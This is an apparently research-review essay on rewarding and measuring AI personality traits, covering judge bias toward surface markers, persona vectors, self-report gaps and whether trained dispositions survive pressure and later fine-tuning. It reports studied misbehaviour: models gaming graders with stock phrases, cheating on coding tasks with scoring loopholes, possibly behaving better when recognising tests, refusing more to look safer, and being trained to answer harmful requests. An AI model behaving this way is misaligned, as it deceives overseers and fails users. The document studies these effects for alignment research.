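The test needs two kinds of pairs. In a marker-only pair, such as the plain and combined answers about speed cameras, both answers do the same thing for the user, but one adds a surface marker. In a conduct-only pair, the answers look alike, but only one does what the trait calls for. The developer could make one by pairing the plain answer with an idle question: "Did the council install the cameras at those ten junctions itself, or did it hire an outside firm?" Both questions are 18 words long and equally polite, but only the reply to the plain answer's question could change the user's conclusion.

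Combining the two edits gives four answers. Suppose a judge of curiosity scores them out of 10 (the scores are invented):

| | Without "What a fascinating question!" | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about earlier years | 7 | 8 |
| Asks the idle question | 4 | 6 |

Asking the useful question adds 3 points without the opener and 2 with it, while the opener adds 1 or 2 points, so this judge gives more weight to conduct than to markers. But training can still favour markers if the policy varies its openings much more than its questions, as the calculation with sixteen answers showed. The developer should therefore also count how often the policy's own answers differ in their openings and how often they differ in their questions.

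The developer will probably use a language model to make the edits, and the model can change more than intended. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* deals with this by rewriting twice, first to exaggerate a feature and then to remove it, so that both answers in a pair come from the rewriter. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The evidence is stronger if the score moves as expected both times. If the judge compares two answers directly, the developer should also present each pair in both orders, in case the judge favours the first answer.

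### What a 76% preference shows

Suppose the developer makes 200 marker-only pairs and the judge prefers the marked answer in 152 of them, or 76%. A judge with no preference would average 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The result is 26 points above chance, which is about seven standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The judge's true rate on messages like these is probably between 70% and 82%. (This assumes 200 separate messages. Ten versions each of 20 messages would be weaker evidence.)

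The marker clearly affects this judge's choices, but the judge may still be right, because some wording is part of a trait. The developer also needs to know what people choose. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, language-model judges preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. A gap like that is good evidence that the judge overrates the marker. If people also chose the marked answer 76% of the time, the developer would still have to decide whether the words help the user or people share the judge's bias.

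The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the bias. A judge that adds 0.1 points for the marker and one that adds 3 points could both prefer the marked answer 76% of the time, so the developer should record the score differences as well. Marker-only pairs don't test how the judge scores conduct. The same judge might choose the useful question over the idle one in 95% of conduct-only pairs, or in only half.

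Two hundred pairs are too few to find a small bias. A judge that preferred the marked answer 55% of the time would be only 1.4 standard errors above chance, and the developer would need about 800 pairs to reach 2.8. The extra pairs may be worth collecting, since GRPO can magnify small differences in reward once the policy's answers are similar.

### Judges that miss a change in substance

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the two halves of this test exactly. Invariance, S, is how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that shouldn't affect it. Sensitivity, R, is how often the judge changes its verdict after an edit that should. A judge that always returns the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0, so a developer who tested only with marker-only pairs could approve a judge that ignores the answers.

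The researchers tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. One model made small edits to sentences and a second checked them. Three people then decided, without knowing which sentence was the original, whether either claimed too much. On average, any two of them agreed on 85% of the pairs. The final set had 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not. Seven models, each from a different company, judged the sentences. For each judge, the researchers chose a cutoff that kept its invariance at 90% or higher.

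On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after 56% of the edits that mattered, the highest rate, and Llama 4 Scout after 9%, the lowest. All seven judges changed their verdict more often when an edit made a claim cover more cases (38% on average) than when it made the claim more certain (26%). Removing a hedge, such as "may", changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

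These figures are for scientific claims, and judges may be better or worse at spotting curiosity. The result about hedges is still a warning for anyone rewarding directness. A judge that overlooks the change from "probably not" to "no" won't stop a model from becoming overconfident, which was also the risk with Kimi K2's rubrics. (The paper's abstract also reports that pressure to be accurate affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but the body of the paper marks that experiment as not measured.)

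The study also shows that a harmless-looking edit can easily change a sentence's meaning. The editing model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In one batch of 46 padded sentences, most readers saw a change in the claim in 67% of them. Stricter instructions didn't fix this, but an automatic check for such phrases reduced the figure to 11%. Even then, people disagreed so much about added detail that the researchers dropped both types of edit that lengthened a sentence. Because marker-only edits could also change the meaning, a developer should have people check at least a sample of those pairs.

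A judge given a specific criterion can still miss a change in the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested 493 pairs, keeping the health conversation and the criterion fixed within each pair and reversing the answer. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did in only 37.7% of pairs.

### Changing what earns the reward

If the judge fails the test, the developer can start by adding messages where the trait would get in the way or should not appear at all, such as the letter due in an hour or a request for the number of metres in a mile. A cheerful opener would lose points there, which should keep it from spreading to every conversation. The Nerdy reward lacked this protection. Shi and colleagues got better results from answers whose tone suited the subject, which indirectly supports this repair.

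Someone has to write these messages and decide what a restrained reply to each would look like. The policy can also learn to distinguish them from other messages. It may stop showing curiosity whenever a user mentions a deadline, even when a question would prevent a serious mistake, and keep using the opener wherever the judge still rewards it.

Another repair is to score acts instead of tone. "Asks about something that could change the conclusion" is a better criterion than "sounds curious", and it is easier to check if the developer names the missing fact for each message. But naming those facts takes work, and the judge may still fail to detect whether an answer meets the criterion, as the 37.7% figure suggests. The policy can also earn the reward by asking a suitable question and then ignoring the reply. To prevent that, the developer could simulate the user's reply and score whether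 the assistant uses it, though this would make training longer and more expensive.

The developer can also set a target level for a trait. A judge might rate warmth from 0 to 10, with the reward highest at 6 and falling on either side, so that a fourth expression of sympathy lowers the reward. The evidence for this is indirect, because Constitutional AI made its assistant less extreme by limiting how strongly the labels favoured one answer, but did not set a target for a trait. The right level also varies, because a grieving user needs more warmth than someone checking a unit conversion. A policy could reach 6 every time by adding one stock sentence of sympathy, so a target limits how many signs of warmth appear without making them more sincere.

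If a specific marker causes the trouble, the developer can subtract it from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × marker score

In the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 answers, a score of 0.8T + 0.4M raised conduct (T) by 0.27 and markers (M) by 1.51. With λ at 0.4, the marker term cancels out and conduct rises by 0.53, almost twice the original gain. With λ at 0.6, the reward becomes 0.8T − 0.2M. Conduct then rises by 0.41 and markers fall by 1.13, which means the developer has begun to train enthusiasm out of the model.

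Real corrections can overshoot in this way. To remove an advantage for long answers, RewardBench, a test for reward models, kept the preferred answers from being longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer was then right on 59.7% of pairs. A policy can also respond to a penalty by switching to a different marker, much as the length penalty in the work by Lamparth and colleagues led to more confident answers.

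### Retraining the grader

The pairs that expose a bias can also be used to correct it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as vagueness, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and retrained reward models to prefer the original chosen answer. Averaged over five features, the models disagreed with people 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often the models and people preferred answers in which the feature was exaggerated fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

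Retraining reduced disagreement over vagueness by 22.8 points but raised disagreement over sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. Unlike the language models acting as judges, these reward models had already preferred sycophantic answers less often than people did, and retraining made them prefer such answers even less. A developer should therefore retrain a grader only against a bias that the paired test has found in it.

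*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains small judges on pairs of answers that share the same message and criterion. In its worked example, a refusal replaces an answer containing illegal instructions. These two answers differ in much more than safety, so a judge of character would need edits that change less besides the trait. Even with good edits, the retrained grader has learned about only the markers in its training pairs, and a policy can exploit any others.

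### Adding judges and people

Using judges from different model families protects against quirks that only one family has. But it multiplies the amount of scoring, and it helps little when the judges make the same mistakes, as the formula for correlated errors shows. The seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* came from different companies, yet all of them were worse at noticing added certainty than added scope. A policy that expressed more certainty without evidence could get past a panel made up of any of them. Developers may gain more by keeping one good judge out of the reward and comparing its scores with the training judge's, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* did with a panel. This works only as long as they don't train on the independent scores.

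Human spot checks can catch mistakes that models share, but people are slow and expensive. If 1% of answers contain a strange new habit, someone reading 100 answers has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance. Readers should also have answers from before training to compare against.

People also respond to surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on MT-Bench, a set of human votes between chatbot answers, using only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. The predictors matched 67.4% of the votes. That may partly reflect people's real preferences, but a policy could win the approval of human checkers in the same way, as the flattering GPT-4o did in its user trial. Checkers need to judge whether an answer served the user, which takes longer than choosing the one they like.

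### Watching the words

Tracking word frequencies takes little compute. At regular points in training, a program compares the frequency of each word or short phrase with its frequency at the start, and lists those that have grown most. A developer using this list would not need to suspect a word such as "goblin" beforehand to notice that the model was using it more.

Choosing which increases to investigate is difficult because some occur by chance. Suppose the program compares 10,000 answers from the start with 10,000 recent ones, and a phrase has gone from 10 appearances to 30, an increase of about 3.2 standard errors. If the program tracks 50,000 similarly common phrases, around 40 will show an increase at least that large by chance alone. Checking the phrases with the largest increases in a fresh sample removes most of the false alarms.

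Word counts miss habits that have no fixed wording, such as agreeing too readily. If the developer penalizes each overused word as it turns up, training may only replace it with another, such as "raccoon" for "goblin".

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for such habits in preference data before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that picks out recurring patterns in a model's activations, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then measured which patterns were stronger in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Across a whole public dataset, these differences predicted how the model changed after training very well (R² = 0.9), but they were less accurate for changes tied to particular kinds of message (0.58). They also found that the dataset rewarded complying with some unsafe requests, and the model trained on it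 scored lower for safety.

The researchers also planted habits, including mentioning goblins, cheerfulness and overconfidence, by changing about 5% of the training data. Removing the offending words from training was less reliable for broad traits than for goblins. Other repairs, such as subtracting a trait's score from the reward, worked more consistently. But the researchers knew which habit they had planted, and a developer usually won't know which habit to look for.

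### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that is associated with a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and it needs only a written description of the trait to start. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how they extract one:

1. A language model answers questions designed to bring out the trait, once with instructions to show it and once with instructions to show the opposite.
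2. A judge model keeps only the answers that follow those instructions.
3. The model under study processes both sets, and the researchers average its activations over all the words of the answers.
4. They subtract one average from the other, which gives v = average with the trait − average with its opposite, at each layer of the model.

A developer can flag training data by running each answer through the model and measuring how far the model's activations lie along v. The developer then sends answers with unusually high values to a person for review or leaves them out of the training data.

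To limit unwanted change, the developer can add v to the activations during training and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering. Because v already pushes the model towards the trait, training needs to change the weights less in that direction. If the push is strong enough, training changes the weights in the opposite direction.

Grant and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with answers containing malicious advice. A judge model rated how "evil" the trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

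| Training | Moderately evil data | Intensely evil data |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 34.3 | 91.7 |
| Preventative steering | 1.3 | 33.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 2.0 | 31.6 |

Inoculation prompting adds instructions to the training messages that encourage the trait, then leaves them out after training. The effect depended on the specific vector used, since a random vector of the same size left 98% of the evil in place.

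This protection also interfered with harmless learning. When the same data also taught the model to write in capital letters, steering at this strength cut the use of capitals from 99% to 51%. Stronger steering lowered the evil score to 2.8 but stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) likewise notes that steering one trait often changes other behaviour.

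Steering also failed for some traits. It reduced a tendency to make things up only from 99.3 to 86.0. For sycophancy, a single fixed inoculation prompt lowered the score from 94.1 to an average of 5.6, while steering with a sycophancy vector lowered it to 56.2 at the strength reported. (The researchers didn't match the side effects of the two methods in that comparison.)

The vectors may also miss dangerous data. Grant and colleagues measured whether each dataset would initially push the model's activations towards its trait. Eight of the nine datasets did, but the sycophancy data pushed very slightly away from the sycophancy vector, even though training on it made the model highly sycophantic. They meant the measurement to predict whether steering would work, so it doesn't directly test data screening, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't treat data as safe just because it doesn't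 register on one vector. If the developer used the vector as a penalty during reinforcement learning, the policy could also learn to show the trait in ways that barely register along v.

### Does the vector capture the disposition or the style?

The extraction method does not separate a trait from a style. Grant and colleagues also used it to make working vectors for pirate speech and for writing in capitals, which are purely stylistic. The vector v for a trait such as curiosity depends on which answers the judge kept in the second step. If the judge accepted showy answers as curious, v would include their enthusiasm.

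Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this with risk-taking. For each of four open models of seven or eight billion parameters, they built five vectors from descriptions of traits, including one made with Runjin Chen's method. They steered the models with these vectors, then gave them personality questionnaires and two games in which a player decides how much risk to take. They counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than that of random vectors.

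| Source of the vector | Changed answers to questionnaires | Changed choices in games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of traits | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weakly and inconsistently | 16 of 16 tests |

The vectors built from descriptions made models call themselves risk-takers but didn't make them take more risks, even at eight times the usual strength. The researchers could also make reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions by combining a vector of each kind. These results are strong evidence against assuming that a vector made from a trait's description controls behavior, though they cover only one trait, fairly small models and single decisions.

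Other results are more favourable. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that directions derived from questionnaires also separated adjectives that fit a trait from those that didn't, so the directions capture more than the questionnaires' wording. But matching "talkative" with extraversion still only requires knowledge about words. Grant and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because the vector led the model to give users malicious advice as well as changing its tone.

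A developer could try building a vector from pairs that differ only in conduct. The useful and idle questions would then contribute the same style to both averages, and the style would cancel out. This is plausible but untested, and the vector might still be too narrow. When Kocielnik and colleagues applied a vector built from a model's choices in one game to the other game, it kept only 7% of its effect.

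## Testing whether the disposition has changed

After checking the reward and training the assistant, a developer still has to find out what the assistant learned. The easiest test is to ask it whether it is curious. The hardest is to train it for another purpose and see whether it still acts curious afterwards. The table ranks five kinds of test roughly by how easily a model could pass them after learning only to sound curious.

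| Test | Example for curiosity | Could a model pass by sounding curious? |
|---|---|---|
| What the model says about itself | It fills in a personality questionnaire | Yes |
| What it chooses | It picks a curious or a formal manner for a conversation | Yes |
| Whether the trait survives pressure | A user tells it to drop the act | Often |
| Whether conduct changes on unrelated tasks | It debugs a program, and either reads the log or guesses | No |
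| Whether the change survives later training | It learns to give quick answers, then gets the debugging task again | No |

Failure on the last test is harder to interpret than failure on the others. A model that stops reading logs after being trained for speed may have been curious before that training, so the test measures how firmly a disposition is fixed as well as whether it exists.

### What a model says about itself

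Psychologists often measure personality by asking people to rate statements about themselves, and many researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) followed up their finding from the previous year that the answers did not reliably predict behaviour. The earlier study compared questionnaire answers with behaviour on tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. In small and medium-sized models, traits went with the behaviours they accompany in people about half the time, close to chance.

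Researchers instructed some models to be agreeable. If a model scored one standard deviation higher for agreeableness on a questionnaire, the odds that it had received those instructions were at least 36 times as high. An equal rise in sycophantic answers changed the odds by at most 38%. The instructions therefore changed how the models described themselves far more than how they behaved.

One possible explanation was that the questionnaires were too general. They measured the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits including extraversion and agreeableness, and broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) puts the correlation between people's self-reports and their behaviour at roughly 0 to 0.20 for qualities such as self-control and risk preference, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. People's stated intentions about a specific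 act predict it better, with a correlation of about 0.47.

Kocielnik and colleagues therefore asked 11 models about specific acts. A model rated its intention to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than a general statement such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". It then played the game. Each model did this in 54 settings, which varied the randomness of its output and the wording of its instructions. The researchers calculated how closely its answers tracked its behaviour across those settings, first with the questionnaire and the task in one conversation and then in separate ones.

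| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The specific questions worked much better than the Big Five, which reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the first three tasks. But for sycophancy, the link disappeared when the task was given in a new conversation. The models' self-descriptions stayed similar (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in the two conversations was uncorrelated (−0.02). Answering the questionnaire had apparently influenced what the models did next. A developer who asks an assistant about flattery and then tests it for flattery in the same conversation may be measuring the effect of the question.

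On implicit bias, models that stated a firmer intention to sort words without bias gave more stereotyped answers in both arrangements. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this reversal because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. A developer who relied on the models' stated intentions would still have mistaken the more biased models for the less biased ones.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear positive link overall when the conversations were separate. Giving models a character to play usually made their self-descriptions steadier but did not restore the link in any of the other nine. These correlations compare a model with itself in different settings. If a model is about equally sycophantic in all of them, there is little variation to predict, so a low correlation is weak evidence that the questionnaire is inaccurate.

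*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing models with one another. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five groups and were very consistent. He then collected 2,500 ordinary replies from the same models. Three judge models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample.

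People and judges agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings, though the figure for wordiness was 0.40. The failure on caution was the most telling, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five traits, yet the models' self-descriptions correlated slightly negatively with them. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

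A mismatch between the questions and the tasks might explain some of this. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reduced that mismatch by turning the questionnaire statements into scenarios, but self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models and four traits.

Contreras also found tentative evidence that judge models' ratings agree with models' self-descriptions more than people's ratings do. In one of his five groups, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. The difference was statistically significant on a single test, without correcting for multiple comparisons, and he calls the pattern suggestive. If the pattern holds up, a developer who sees an assistant's self-description and a judge's score agree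 could mistake another correlated grader error for confirmation.

Character training can make self-report even weaker evidence. Maiya and colleagues had their models describe their own characters during training, so asking for another description partly tests recall of that training. Self-report can still reveal a failed training run, because a model that doesn't even describe itself as curious has probably not learned much from a description of curiosity.

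### What a model chooses

Maiya and colleagues looked at which traits a model chose to show, instead of using questionnaires. They gave it two words from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one for the conversation without saying which. After the model answered an ordinary user's message, a judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, decided from the reply which trait it had picked.

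After 25,000 such replies, the researchers turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The chance that a model picks trait a over trait b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E(b) − E(a))/400))

where E is a trait's score. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. With 150 traits, each one takes part in about 333 comparisons, but any particular pair comes up only about twice, so the scores depend on the formula to connect traits that rarely met.

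Before training, Qwen leaned towards being methodical and formal, Llama towards being colloquial, and Gemma towards being excitable and even anxious. After training on the loving persona, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The scores also spread out, which means the models' preferences became stronger.

The test can distinguish fairly similar personas. The flourishing persona, which cares about humanity and tells people hard truths, raised traits connected with ethics and made the model less inclined to be sycophantic. The loving persona made the model more contemplative and gentle. A developer revising a trait list can use the test to find side effects that the list doesn't mention.

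Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions that describe only wanted behaviour, yet the Elo scores of opposite traits fell after training. They take this as a sign that the models had learned the spirit of the constitution and not just its letter. But Elo scores are relative, so some traits have to fall when others rise, and the only evidence is in which ones fell. A drop in arrogance after training for love is reassuring, but a model that had learned which words go together could produce the same result.

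A bigger problem is that the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher whose answers the models had learned to imitate. If a student picked up GLM's way of sounding gentle, GLM would probably classify it as gentle. All three students also had the same teacher, so some of the rise from 0.44 to 0.87 may come from three models learning to write like GLM. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judges may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend repeating the work with human raters and other judges.

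Even with a perfect judge, this test would show only which manner a model prefers when it gives up nothing by choosing either one. A person might pick "curious" from a list of adjectives but never stay late to find out why an experiment failed. A stronger test would require the model to give something up. For example, it could limit the assistant to a few searches and check whether it uses one to verify a user's claim. The menus of gambles that Dhoot and colleagues used for risk aversion came closer to this, because the options had different consequences.

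### Whether the trait survives pressure

Maiya and colleagues reasoned that a model with a deeply learned character would keep it even when asked to stop acting, because it would have no other self to return to. To test this, they took 500 messages and added one of eight instructions meant to make the model drop a role, such as to "respond in a natural, genuine way that feels true to your real identity".

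To score the replies, they trained a small classifier to guess which of the 11 personas had produced each one. If the classifier could still identify the sarcastic model after the instruction, the sarcasm had persisted. Models that had a persona only in their instructions easily went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Personas created by steering the models' activations held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained personas were the most robust on average.

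The researchers also tested whether a trained model returned to its persona after the original model had written the first answer. The table gives each model's score after DPO alone and after the extra stage of writing about itself.

| Model | DPO only | DPO and writing about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

These are F1 scores, on which a perfect classifier scores 1. For a single persona, such as the sarcastic one, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of answers labeled sarcastic that come from the sarcastic model and the share of the sarcastic model's answers that the classifier labels sarcastic. The comparison does not include the original models, so it measures the benefit of the extra stage, not of character training as a whole.

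But the classifier may be detecting only style. The poetic persona uses metaphor and rhyme, and the mathematical one makes analogies with mathematics, so a classifier could identify either from vocabulary, regardless of what the answer advises. The loving, flourishing and misaligned personas have more to do with values, but Maiya and colleagues report second-turn scores averaged over all 11 personas. High scores on the stylistic personas could therefore hide lower scores on those that matter most for conduct.

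A developer could test whether a classifier relies on tone by having another model rewrite every answer in the same neutral tone before classifying it. If a user wants to spend £40,000 on opening a café, a sycophantic assistant would approve the plan and a flourishing one would warn about the rent, and that difference should remain after the rewrite. If the classifier could no longer tell the two assistants apart, it had been relying on tone. Rewriting would probably lose some content, so the developer would need to check a sample by hand.

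A model may stay in character because the manner has become its default, or because training has left it unable to write in any other way. Asking a sarcastic model for a formal letter of condolence would help to distinguish the two, since a model with a sarcastic disposition should still be able to write one. Persistence is therefore desirable mainly in traits that users shouldn't be able to switch off, such as honesty.

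Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested those parts in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and caution, then instructed it to play a harmful character. They compared it with a baseline model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning without the trait data. The scores below are averages over five tests of health and mental health advice, and higher is better.

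| Character in the instructions | Baseline | Trained on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives inaccurate or misleading medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives disallowed mental health advice | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical character lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 points and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. Both models improved by about the same amount when the character was helpful, so the training had not simply made the model ignore its instructions. This is better evidence than a persona classifier's, because the scores depend on the quality of the advice rather than its tone.

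It is less clear how far the resistance extends beyond what the model practised. Some training conversations included adversarial framing, so the model was partly trained to resist pressure. The trained model also refuses more often overall, and the researchers don't report how many of its better scores under harmful instructions came from refusing.

### Whether conduct changes on unrelated tasks

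The same OpenAI study is the largest test of whether rewarding traits changes conduct elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote descriptions of fifteen traits and twelve domains, including health, law, education and creative writing. A language model then wrote conversations that each combined one trait with one domain, along with criteria for what a good answer should do and which failures it should avoid. For truthfulness in health, the assistant might have to correct an unsupported medical claim. For cautious planning in engineering, it might have to introduce a risky firmware update in stages.

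These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was ordinary. On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. That shows only that the model learned what it was trained to do, so the researchers also ran 53 tests that others had built for other purposes, covering deception, cheating, safety and health.

The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of the 53 tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all of them. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The model did significantly worse on three tests. It also improved on a test of deceptive tool use, although the trait data did not explicitly train good behaviour with tools.

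Some of those tests resemble the training conversations, since a question about honesty in medicine is fairly close to a test of honesty in general. To reduce the overlap, the researchers trained another model on trait data from health alone and tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17, with 14 significant gains, one significant decline and an average gain of 11.3 points. On coding tasks that have no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A third model, trained without health or science data, improved on health tests.

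(The coding result may depend on the details of the test. In a separate check of the model trained in all twelve domains, it and the baseline both misbehaved on impossible coding tasks nearly half the time.)

In a further control, Jagadeesh and colleagues reused the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead. The resulting model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The trait-trained model therefore improved because of what the grader rewarded, since reading and answering difficult conversations was not enough.

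### How much of the gain was refusal?

A model can look safer by refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers kept only the questions that both models had answered. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

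That average is less impressive than it appears, because seven of the 20 tests measure the traits the model trained on. Scores improved by an average of 0.199 on those seven and 0.061 on the other 13. Two of the 13, a test of scheming (+0.002) and a test of deception in written reasoning (−0.003), showed almost no difference between the models, so refusals may account for much of any gain on those two. On the rest, the improvement is smaller but remains, including 0.078 for medical questions and 0.218 for not cheating at code.

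The model might also behave better only when it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used material from real conversations, where that is harder. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The improvement does seem to reach real use, at a fraction of the size that artificial tests suggest. (The tests also measure different things, so recognising a test is only one possible reason for the gap.)

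The study's design leaves other uncertainties. OpenAI trained the models, built many of the tests and reported the results. The error bars cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. The trained model also scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline on a difficult programming benchmark, which none of the traits would obviously cause, so the two runs may have differed in some general way. The control with the helpfulness reward makes it less likely that such a difference explains all the results.

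### Which traits, and is there one disposition?

The fifteen traits are mostly about honesty, caution and fairness. They include showing uncertainty, accepting correction, protecting people with less power and keeping options open. None of them is warmth, wit or curiosity. The closest is probably "situational attunement", which means reading the user's state and giving help in a form they can use.

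The criteria for each conversation named specific acts that a grader could check, such as correcting a false medical claim. The study is therefore good evidence that rewarding specific good conduct can change conduct elsewhere. What it can show about personality is limited, because it did not reward answers for sounding honest and so doesn't show what would happen if the criteria had described a tone.

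Jagadeesh and colleagues also asked whether good behaviour on different tests has a common source. If one disposition towards honesty affected the results of many tests, models that did well on one should do well on others. Across 33 tests and 13 OpenAI models, the average correlation between two tests was 0.107, while chance would usually give between −0.019 and 0.029. The strongest pattern in the scores explained 28.2% of the variation between models, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% by chance. The tests do seem to share a common source, but its influence is weak, and a model's good score on one test does little to predict its score on another.

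Smaller studies give less reason for optimism. Maiya and colleagues ran their flourishing, loving and misaligned models on standard benchmarks and report a notable decline only for the misaligned persona. But on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one. The flourishing persona is supposed to tell hard truths, so on this test Qwen moved away from the persona's description. Llama's score fell by 3 points with the flourishing persona, while Gemma's rose slightly with both, so the personas had no consistent effect on truthfulness.

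Khursheed and colleagues found that a rule learned in conversation did not carry over to work with tools. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on constitutions with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The trained models almost always picked the listed cheese, and they cheated less than the original model on short written tasks with an obvious scoring loophole. On larger coding tasks that required acting over many steps, they cheated about as often as the original. In simulated workplace dilemmas, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original.

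The difference between these results and OpenAI's may come from scale, the training method, or the tasks. Khursheed and colleagues used a model with 20 billion parameters and adjusted it with a small add-on instead of changing all its weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its model. Two of the five rules in each constitution were arbitrary preferences, which the researchers chose because they are easy to measure.

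### Whether the change survives later training

Developers rarely make character training the last stage. They may go on to train the model on code or tool use, and customers may fine-tune it on their own data. To test how later training affects a trait, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores for the trait fell.

| Test | Fall in the comparison model | Fall in the trait-trained model |
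|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model still learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the comparison model. The large difference was in areas unrelated to medicine, where the comparison model got much worse and the trait-trained model mostly didn't.

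The comparison model was a version from before any reinforcement learning, not the baseline from the main experiments. Unlike that version, the trait-trained model had received both the trait data and a great deal of ordinary reinforcement learning, either of which could have made its behaviour harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't separate the two effects. Running the same fine-tuning on the main baseline would have separated them.

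Khursheed and colleagues ran a harder test, using reinforcement learning to reward the models directly for breaking their rules. In one version, they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that came in a particular form. Before this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests. After 60 steps, it did so for 82%, compared with 60% for the character-trained models. By 120 steps, the two rates were about the same.

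Character training slowed the learning but didn't prevent it. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other messages, the rate at 120 steps was lower but still high, at 65%. The rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused the delay, because training on a constitution without that rule slowed the learning about as much.

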